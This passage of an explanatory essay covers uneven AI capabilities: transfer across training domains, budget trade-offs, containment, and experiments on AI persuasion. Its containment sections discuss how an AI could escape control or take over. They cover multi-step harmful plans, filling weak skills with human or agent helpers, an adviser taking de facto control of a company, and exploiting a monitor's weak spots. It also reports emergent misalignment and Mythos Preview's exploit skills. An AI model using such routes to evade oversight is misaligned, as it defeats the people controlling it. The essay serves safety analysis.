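Artificial tasks that are new to every model avoid the main flaw and let researchers control how different B is from A. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model the code of a function that changes a string of digits, together with an output, and asked for several inputs that would produce it. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, both 132 and 637 produce 132.

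After training on 18 functions, the model got about 90% right on new functions of the same kind. It stayed above 80% when it had to find more inputs for each output, but got only 6% right on functions whose output was longer or shorter than the input. In most of its failures, it stopped working backwards from the output and guessed whole strings until it ran out of space.

Adding training problems that had exactly one solution made the model work backwards nearly twice as often on the unfamiliar tasks, and its accuracy rose substantially. These problems were less like the test than the original training problems, but they rewarded the right method more clearly.

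Other models also fail on tasks that differ only slightly from their training. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that one type of model, trained on visual puzzles with small grids, was 44 points less accurate on large grids with the same rules. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), a model learned to answer questions about directions without practising certain combinations. When asked where south is for someone facing east, it almost always answered "behind" instead of "right". "Behind" is correct only for someone facing north.

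The next table lists some of the results, from near to far transfer. The scores come from different tests, so the sizes of the gains are only roughly comparable.

| Trained on | Tested on | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing functions on digits | New functions of the same kind | About 90% correct | Pang and Wang |
| Undoing functions on digits | Functions that change the length | 6% correct | Pang and Wang |
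| Mathematics | Graduate-level science | Up about 5 points | Wu and colleagues |
| Tables | Simulating programs | Up 14.6 points | Yang and colleagues |
| Following instructions | Using software tools | Down 9.8 points | Wu and colleagues |
| Following instructions or using tools | Mathematics, science and code | Within 2 points | Wu and colleagues |

Training a model in one domain helps most in domains with similar demands, as it does in people and as the theory of identical elements predicts. But models can fail at a task very close to the one they trained on, such as the same puzzle on a larger grid, that a person who understood the rules could probably do. They also sometimes improve at tasks so unlike the training that the average effect in people was zero. And training in one domain can make a model clearly worse in another, whereas children who learn chess don't lose their ability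 to read.

Several of the gains in moderately related domains may come from skill the model already had, so it is uncertain how much transfer in models differs from transfer in people. Unlike a person starting a mathematics course, a model may already have been trained on most of the world's published science.

Games are a closer parallel to the chess studies. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that training models on one visual game mostly helped with that game rather than others. Practice at crossing a frozen lake made a model worse at 2048, a puzzle about sliding numbered tiles. On single-step visual tasks, training on a varied category carried over better than training on a narrow one such as geometry.

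### A finite training budget

Even if training in one domain did no harm to others, it would leave less time to train in them. Shu and Wei (2026) model this trade-off mathematically in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. Each training step moves the AI's parameters a small distance, and the training budget is the sum of those distances. They divide each step among the AI's abilities according to how strongly it affects each one. The shares add up to one, so a larger share for mathematics leaves less for everything else.

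Shared structure can reduce this cost. A number called the coupling, written κ, describes how far the changes that improve one ability also improve another. It is 1 if the two need exactly the same changes, 0 if they need unrelated ones, and negative if improving one damages the other. If training affects all abilities equally strongly, the result is roughly

gain in ability *i* ≈ Σⱼ κᵢⱼ × (training directed at ability *j*).

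In an invented example with a budget of ten units, mathematics and coding have a coupling of 0.5, and negotiation has a coupling of 0 with both.

| Units for mathematics, coding and negotiation | Gain in mathematics | Gain in coding | Gain in negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 6, 0, 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Moving four units from mathematics to coding lowers mathematics by only two points, because coding practice also improves mathematics. Moving the same four units to negotiation lowers mathematics by four points and coding by two. A developer who cares mostly about mathematics and code would therefore neglect negotiation, and the system would become more uneven.

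Shu and Wei report no experiments, and part of their conclusion follows from their definitions, because shares that must add up to one trade off against each other no matter how the abilities change. Their main theorem is also about the minimum gains that training guarantees, and the actual gains may be much larger. Whether abilities compete depends on the couplings, which have to be measured.

Wu and colleagues compared the directions in which training in different domains moved the parameters of two models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Mathematics and science scored 0.02 in one model and 0.05 in the other. Both scores are small, but every pair that included instruction following or tool use scored within about 0.002 of zero.

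They also trained one model on all five domains together. The larger version scored 45.7% and 47.2% on two years of the school contest, while a specialist trained only on mathematics scored 39.2% and 39.9%, even though the specialist was trained on more mathematical problems (38,400, against 25,800). On a test of following instructions, the mixed model did worse than the specialist, 37.9% against 42.8%. These results would fit if mathematics has positive couplings with science and code, and instruction following has almost none with anything. However, the mixed model had a larger total training budget. Mathematics made up a quarter of its mixture, so it must have been trained on about 103,000 problems in total.

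The trade-off is easier to see in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), which compares selections of examples for fine-tuning. A selection that favoured mathematics gave 42.5% on the school contest and 20.4% on a coding test. The best selection for code gave 28.3% on the contest and 25.2% on the coding test.

We can't use a fixed budget to predict how uneven later systems will be, because companies keep increasing their budgets. With twice as many units, the developer in the invented example could improve all three abilities. But judging by the model, the abilities will still be uneven if the developer keeps dividing training among them in the same way.

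### Evidence that training can spread widely

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. Although the training contained nothing about ethics or politics, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave people. When users in the examples asked for insecure code for a course, the model behaved normally after training.

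This narrow training had a very wide effect, but it changed how the model behaves without making it more skilled at anything. GPT-4o could already write hostile text because its training data contained plenty of it. The fine-tuning seems to have shifted a general tendency that affects every answer, and a similar shift could not supply knowledge that a model lacks. The result is good evidence that developers can't assume narrow training has narrow effects, but it gives little reason to expect that an AI with superhuman skill in mathematics would also become a superhuman negotiator.

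General-purpose models have also succeeded at work that usually needs a specialised system. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). However, specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

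Historical ciphers are a stronger case in one respect, because nobody had published solutions that the models could have memorised. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026) reports that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of them that autumn. An engineer named Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

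However, books and websites explain methods for breaking old ciphers, and models have been trained on letters from the same period. A model that can program can also write software to try thousands of keys and check whether the result is readable French. Code is useful for designing proteins too. Both successes could therefore come from programming skill combined with knowledge from pretraining, which would make programming an element shared by many tasks.

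Outsiders don't know how much material about proteins or ciphers OpenAI included in pretraining, or whether it gave the models practice problems in either subject. The successes fit the contingent reading, in which developers have to train each ability separately, if the models had a lot of practice, and are better evidence for a single general ability if they had none. To test whether the material mattered, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without it and give that model the same letters and protein targets.

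## What unevenness means for containing an AI system

Containment means keeping an AI system's actions and influence within limits that people set. A company might run a model on computers with no internet access, or have an employee approve every payment the model makes. These limits matter most when the system works against them or when someone tries to use it to do harm.

Training in one domain has a patchy effect on others, so developers may have to contain systems that are superhuman at some things and mediocre at others. Whether this is easier than containing an evenly capable system depends largely on how many skills a harmful plan requires.

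### Plans that need several skills

Suppose a harmful plan has four steps, each of which needs a different skill. The system would succeed at three of them 99% of the time and at the fourth 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. Perfecting the three strong skills would barely change this figure, but doubling the weak one would double it. On this argument, a system with superhuman strengths may still be fairly safe, because its weakest relevant skill limits what it can do. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model of this kind conjunctive, because the disaster happens only if several conditions all hold.

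A cybersecurity test shows how much a long chain of steps can limit an AI system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model solved 73% of expert-level exercises that each test particular security skills. It also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would have been harder to attack.

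If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a system would need to succeed at each one 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish 72%. A long plan is therefore hard for a slightly unreliable system to finish, but a small gain in reliability makes it much easier.

The calculation for the four-step plan assumes a single attempt. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 5% to 63%. Real attempts are less independent, because models tend to repeat their mistakes, as Kelly and colleagues found with easy questions. Failed attempts may also alert overseers. If overseers notice half of the failures and shut the system down the first time they notice one, its chance of ever succeeding is only about 9%, however many times it tries. The reassuring argument is therefore strongest where failures are easy to see.

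### Harm that needs only one skill

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) argues that an AI could be dangerous without being superhuman in every domain. A single "crucial capability" might be enough, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation.

Suppose a system has four separate routes to serious harm, with a 60% chance of succeeding on one and a 2% chance on each of the others. The probability that all four fail is 0.4 × 0.98³, or 38%, so at least one succeeds 62% of the time. Nearly all of the danger comes from the system's strongest skill, and its weakness on the other three routes does little to offset that danger.

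How skilled an AI must be to cause serious harm depends on the type of harm and on people's defences. Sotala distinguishes an advantage big enough for world domination from the much smaller one needed to cause a catastrophe, which he defines as ten million deaths or more. He also points out that the level of biological skill that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are.

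The next table compares two invented systems with the same average ability. The even system has a 50% chance of success at each of four skills. The uneven one has a 90% chance at two of them and a 10% chance at the other two.

| Skills the harmful plan needs | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 6% | 1% |
| The uneven system's two strong skills | 25% | 81% |
| The uneven system's two weak skills | 25% | 1% |
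| Any one of the four | 94% | 99% |

The first and last rows follow from the rule that, for a given average, the product of several numbers is largest when they are equal. Unevenness therefore always lowers the chance of success when a plan needs every skill. Applying the same rule to the chances of failure shows that unevenness always raises the chance of success when any one skill is enough.

However, this comparison holds the average fixed, and developers usually make a system uneven by adding strengths rather than by weakening it. If the even system improved to 90% at two skills and stayed at 50% at the others, it would become more uneven and be at least as good at every plan in the table. Unevenness is reassuring only compared with a system that is strong at everything.

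People can also lift an AI system's limits themselves because it is so good at one thing. Sotala imagines a company with an AI adviser whose advice has never been wrong. Officially the adviser only makes suggestions, but no manager wants to risk their job by rejecting one, so in practice it runs the company. The adviser needs superhuman business judgement to gain this control, but it doesn't need any skill at escaping containment.

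### Covering a weakness

A system's weakest skill limits it only if it has to rely on that skill. In the four-step plan, if a person who succeeds 80% of the time takes over the step at which the system succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that the whole plan works rises from 5% to 78%.

An AI system can sometimes use one of its strengths to make up for a weakness. For example, when AI models were poor at producing images with readable text, they made slides by writing code, which they did well. A system can also use other software, such as a calculator if it makes arithmetic mistakes.

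Other models are a third source of help. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial report that no single AI agent could produce. One agent searches for company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. Tomašev and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as such a "patchwork". Specialised agents are often cheaper than the best general model, so companies have a reason to combine them. This form of AGI could also appear suddenly if someone introduced better software for dividing tasks among existing agents.

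People could be part of the patchwork, doing laboratory work or other specialised jobs while the agents set the objectives.

A system can get this kind of help only if it notices that it needs it, and the models that built faulty chess pages for Mineault and colleagues often didn't. A second model may miss the same problems as the first. Some of the tasks a system is weak at are also hard to delegate. A helper can run one experiment without knowing what it is for, but can't decide which of five plans is the most realistic without understanding all five.

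A human helper can also refuse or tell someone. If only people can make up for a system's weakness, its overseers should learn a lot by watching its contact with people. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping networks of agents separate from the open internet and the financial system, with people checking code, payments and messages before they take effect outside. Such checks limit the outside help agents can get as well as the actions they can take, though a person may struggle to judge code from a system that programs better than anyone.

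### Dependence on people and lack of common sense

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, see both advantages and dangers in unevenness. A very jagged system may be too specialized to carry out a complex plan across several domains without people to fill its gaps. In their view, this arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than one with more even abilities.

They call this danger the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish folklore. Even without a harmful plan, a system might do harm because it has superhuman ability in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. For instance, if it were told to cut a hospital's electricity bill, it might find a brilliant way that switches off the blood bank's refrigerators.

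Poor judgement can make an AI system safer by keeping it dependent on people, which makes it harder for the system to act alone. But a lack of common sense also makes accidents and misuse more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives some support to this second concern. It describes the model as Anthropic's best-behaved so far by almost every measure, but warns that its rare bad actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

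Morris and colleagues also treat a rising capability floor as a warning sign. Complex attacks usually combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of a particular field, so a system that improves at its weakest tasks may succeed at plans that used to fail. A rising floor can also lower the jaggedness index, so a falling index is not evidence that a system is becoming safer. But watching only the floor would miss a sudden rise in a single skill. These arguments are not based on measurements, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how jaggedness relates to actual harm.

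### Weaknesses that end suddenly

In *The Shape of AI*, a post on his blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick argues that a system is "only as functional as its worst components". Mollick worked on the experiment with management consultants that gave the jagged frontier its name. In one of his examples, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence, in two days. This would normally take about 12 years of work. But the AI couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant a person still had to be involved.

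Mollick calls such a weakness a bottleneck. He expects AI companies to concentrate on bottlenecks, because fixing one makes all the skills it was limiting more useful. In his example, the models could already summarise a document well, and once Google released a much better image generator, they could turn the summary into polished slides almost at once.

The four-step plan shows why this matters for safety. Suppose that developers improve a system over four generations:

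| Generation | Chance of success at each of three steps | Chance at the fourth step | Chance for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Second | 90% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Third | 99% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Fourth | 99% | 90% | 87% |

Someone who tested only the whole plan would see the system fail at least 95% of the time for three generations and then mostly succeed. They would miss the danger building up over those generations because the weak step kept making the plan fail.

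A company that relies on a weakness for safety may also be trying to remove that weakness for commercial reasons. Poor long-term memory, for example, would make it harder for a system to pursue a secret plan over several months, but it also makes the system a worse assistant. Mollick says memory may be the next bottleneck, and he expects little warning when a company solves it.

Some of his bottlenecks don't depend on AI's abilities. A new drug still needs trials in real patients and a regulator's approval, however quickly an AI can invent it. Limits of this kind are a better basis for containment because a more capable model doesn't automatically remove them, though people still can, for instance by approving applications without reading them.

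### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's models went through a change like this in cybersecurity. An attacker must find a flaw in software and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers described their best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its weakness at developing exploits limited what an attacker could do with the flaws it found.

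Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts in a test on flaws in the Firefox web browser. That limit lasted about a month. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* and got 181 working exploits. They hadn't explicitly trained the model for this, and they attribute the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently.

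Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software first.

Some critics suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The margin of error runs from 3 to 13 months.

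The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so some of the rise may reflect a more expensive search rather than a better model. On curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though earlier AI tools had probably already found most of curl's flaws. If the ability to find flaws improved only a little, a sharp rise in one lagging skill was enough to make the combination dangerous.

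Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies' claims, was sceptical about much of the excitement, but he also stressed in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that an AI can cause harm without being AGI.

The same model made much less difference to Anthropic's assessment of biological weapons. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be about the same as from its earlier models. It asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

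In one trial, biologists with no weapons experience had up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure. Those who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. Any one of these errors would have ruined the procedure, so even with the better model, no one wrote a procedure that would work.

Mythos Preview was uneven within biology too. It nearly matched leading specialists on a test of designing biological sequences. Its main weakness was judgement. It tended to choose complicated plans over simple ones, and it elaborated on bad ideas instead of questioning them. An expert can supply the missing judgement, which is why Anthropic describes the model as multiplying abilities that people already have. The weakness therefore limits misuse by novices much more than misuse by experts.

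Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it had to rely more on opinion because the model scored near the maximum on many of the company's most objective tests. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model's other abilities seemed less alarming than its cybersecurity skills, but added that nobody could be sure.

### Building narrow systems on purpose

If uneven abilities can make a system easier to contain, developers could choose the gaps deliberately. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed this at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied large-scale risks. He wanted a way to use superintelligent problem-solving before anyone knew how to make a superintelligent agent safe. It would work roughly as follows:

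1. Developers take an AI that can improve other AI systems, and have it write the smallest program that can still learn a wide range of subjects. (MDL stands for "minimum description length".) Facts take up space and a learner can pick them up later, so the smallest program should contain very few.
2. They make copies of this learner and teach each one a single speciality, such as aerodynamics.
3. They can shrink each specialist again, which removes whatever its job doesn't require, including the ability to learn.
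4. They restart each specialist from the same saved state for every task, so that it can't gather information over time.
5. They connect several specialists to do larger jobs, such as designing an aircraft.

The proposal relies on the fact that no amount of reasoning can supply the vocabulary of Chinese or the unit costs in StarCraft. Similarly, a system that had never received any information about people would have great difficulty manipulating them.

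Drexler raises several objections himself. Safe specialists could together form a dangerous system, just as a team of engineers can do things no member could do alone. Judging how much a superintelligence could infer from the information it does receive may be very hard. The line between designing and planning is also blurred, because an engineer who designs a circuit and a strategist who plans a campaign both look for means to an end.

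Another difficulty is that some narrow skills may require broad training. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes experiments on an artificial task in which skills build on one another. Some networks had to train on a wide range of problems to learn a narrow skill, because the easier problems prepared them for the harder ones. Developers could instead train a broad model and remove the parts they don't want, but the paper finds that skills are often spread across a network, which makes them difficult to remove cleanly.

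Developers also build modern language models in the opposite way to Drexler's plan, by first training them on a large share of what people have written. A developer who followed the plan would have to give up much of what makes these models useful.

Narrowness doesn't help if the speciality is dangerous. When Anthropic's researchers improved their model's general coding and reasoning, the model also gained the ability to exploit software flaws. A system that knew only programming might well have the same ability. Deliberate narrowness makes most sense for systems like theorem provers, whose subject is harmless by itself and whose answers another program can check.

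### Testing one domain at a time

A test in one domain is weak evidence about another. Suppose that, before any tests, there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerously good at cyberattacks, and it then gets a reassuring result on a biology test. If 90% of safe models and 70% of models that are dangerous at cyberattacks get that result, the chance of danger falls only to 8%. If the model instead got a reassuring result on a cybersecurity test, and 95% of safe models but only 20% of dangerous ones get that result, the chance would fall to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but the results for Mythos Preview suggest that the difference between the two kinds of test is real.

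A strong result in one domain still helps testers decide what to test next. For example, if a model gets much better at coding, they should first test dangerous skills that depend on coding.

Testers need to examine the separate steps of a plan as well as the whole. The AI Security Institute's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, focused on computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections about ordinary office systems and didn't finish, so testers learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. According to Epoch AI, the institute had reported by June that the version Anthropic gave to its partners completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

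Short tests can also miss how a system behaves over long periods. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before using the model more widely inside the company. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

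Tests of a single model can't reveal what it could do with help. Tomašev and colleagues suggest measuring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watching for stable groups that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve alone.

Developers also use AI models to monitor other AI models, and the monitors are uneven too. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans describes a bridge with equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A monitor's average score can understate its weaknesses in the same way. A system trying to avoid detection would do more damage than the equivalent of the 6.8-metre average implies, because it could look for the monitor's weak spots and keep to them.

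## Whether persuasion will be among the superhuman skills

An AI system doesn't have to bypass its restrictions if it can persuade someone to lift them. People disagree sharply about whether AI will become good enough at persuasion for this to be a serious danger. In an October 2023 post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted uneven progress, with AI surpassing people at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence.

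The view that skill follows feedback suggests the opposite. A persuader seldom learns how well an argument worked, because a listener may nod out of politeness or change their mind a week later. An AI model has been trained on many arguments but has rarely had the chance to try two of them on similar listeners and compare the results. Hiring thousands of people for it to practise on would be expensive. Developers could also let models practise on one another, but an argument that persuades a model may not persuade a person.

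Persuasion might also have a low ceiling, so even a perfect persuader could do only slightly better than a good one. Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling, since any careful adult can force a draw, while chess has a high one. Sceptics place persuasion closer to noughts and crosses. They argue that, beyond a modest level of skill, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. Most great politicians rose to power once, in circumstances that suited them, so their careers are poor evidence of a skill that would work anywhere. Listeners also tend to resist when they notice someone trying to change their minds.

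The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think chance limits what anyone can achieve in many fields and that people are already close to the limit. They predict AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A reply to their essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that we can't easily tell the limit of human ability from the limit of what is possible. For example, people's predictions of protein structures had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

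### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. On average, people who had these conversations moved about nine points further towards the model's position than a control group did. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message.

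The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, companies' own models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

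Personalisation made the least difference, although many people had expected it to be AI's great advantage because a politician on television has to use the same words for everyone. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, deep canvassing and appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. Models that made more checkable claims tended to persuade more, with each extra claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

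The extra claims were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made it more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

These results only partly support the idea that persuasiveness rises with general ability. Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same later training. Among the companies' own models, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. It was also more persuasive than the older version of GPT-4o, which was about the same size, so OpenAI's later training must account for most of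 that difference.

The reply-choosing method shows that developers can create feedback on persuasion. The researchers trained a model to predict changes of mind from 56,283 conversations with measured results. The model then picked the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for the companies' own models, perhaps because those models' possible replies were more alike.

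The evidence is less clear on which kind of training works best. In the same experiments, training models to imitate successful conversations produced no significant gain in persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested single texts on 835 readers and found nearly the reverse. Training models to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added almost nothing.

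### From parity to a lead

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies comparing how well language models and people persuade, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, which is indistinguishable from zero.

That average combines quite different results, and chance would not explain about 76% of the variation between them. The model, the topic and whether there was a conversation together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies, but several factors together can easily explain only 12 results. Seven of the 12 came from single messages, the less persuasive format, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the finding of parity describes an earlier generation of AI.

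Bocconi University describes research in which even small models matched people at persuading with a single message, and treats this as a sign of a ceiling on persuasion. But the same model persuades more in conversation, so part of that ceiling may be due to the single-message format rather than to a limit on persuasion in general.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, AI changed the views of 13.6% of people and a video changed those of about 5.9%, though the researchers took the video figure from an earlier study and adjusted it to match their participants.

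The comparison favours AI because the videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections. A campaign manager can use the result to choose the more effective format, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is more skilled than a person who has the same opportunity.

Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least, even though xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a test of expert knowledge. This is another reason to doubt that a model's scores on difficult questions reliably predict its persuasiveness.

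### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026; released in June, revised in November), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders on the same task. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 written conversations, each with a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that discussed something unrelated. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

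The first three experiments were about ten British policy issues. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The next table gives each group's effect on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
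| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 people, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters voted on which issues everyone would argue about, and the most persuasive could win up to £1,000.

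AI's advantage appeared on all ten issues. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and the best individual, a coached debater, was four points behind the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

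#### Coaching the debaters

In the second experiment, 43 debaters returned to learn from the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, argue with it, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. This was the first feedback the researchers had given them on how persuasive they were.

After two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could be chance. Compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment, the debaters trailed AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

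This result offers only weak support for the idea that good feedback would quickly produce better persuaders. But eight hours is very little practice compared with the months SF spent memorising digits.

#### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

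Compared with the unrelated conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence has a margin of error of about 3.4 pence. It was 10.8 pence in the first version of the paper, which Clark (2026) summarised in June in *Import AI 462*.

The AI persuaded slightly more people to donate than the canvassers did, but most of its advantage came from larger donations. Participants also rated it more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to. However, giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy decision, whereas canvassers normally ask for regular payments from people's own bank accounts.

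### Where the advantage came from

In the first experiment, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI limited to about the debaters' message length and speed.

The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. The limits also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only seven.

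Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and people. AI's main advantage therefore seems to be supplying a lot of relevant information very quickly, which didn't require it to be better than a champion debater at choosing an example or judging a listener's mood.

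Wojtowicz's *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* treats persuasion by information as a computational problem, to explain why it takes people so much work. This fits the experience of the debaters, who had to recall a fact, decide whether it helped and type it out while someone waited.

The researchers limited length and speed together in the experiment, so we can't tell which mattered more. They also stopped everyone from pasting text and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. If pasting had been allowed, a debater with a file of prepared paragraphs might have made up some of the difference.

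Chen and colleagues' results fit the explanation less well. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, although the same instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok. Within conversations, persuasion was almost unrelated to the use of sources and numbers but strongly related to suggestions such as signing a petition. However, a model may suggest a petition mainly to people who already seem to agree. The volume of information is the best explanation of AI's lead over the debaters, but other models may persuade in other ways.

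### Whether this counts as transfer

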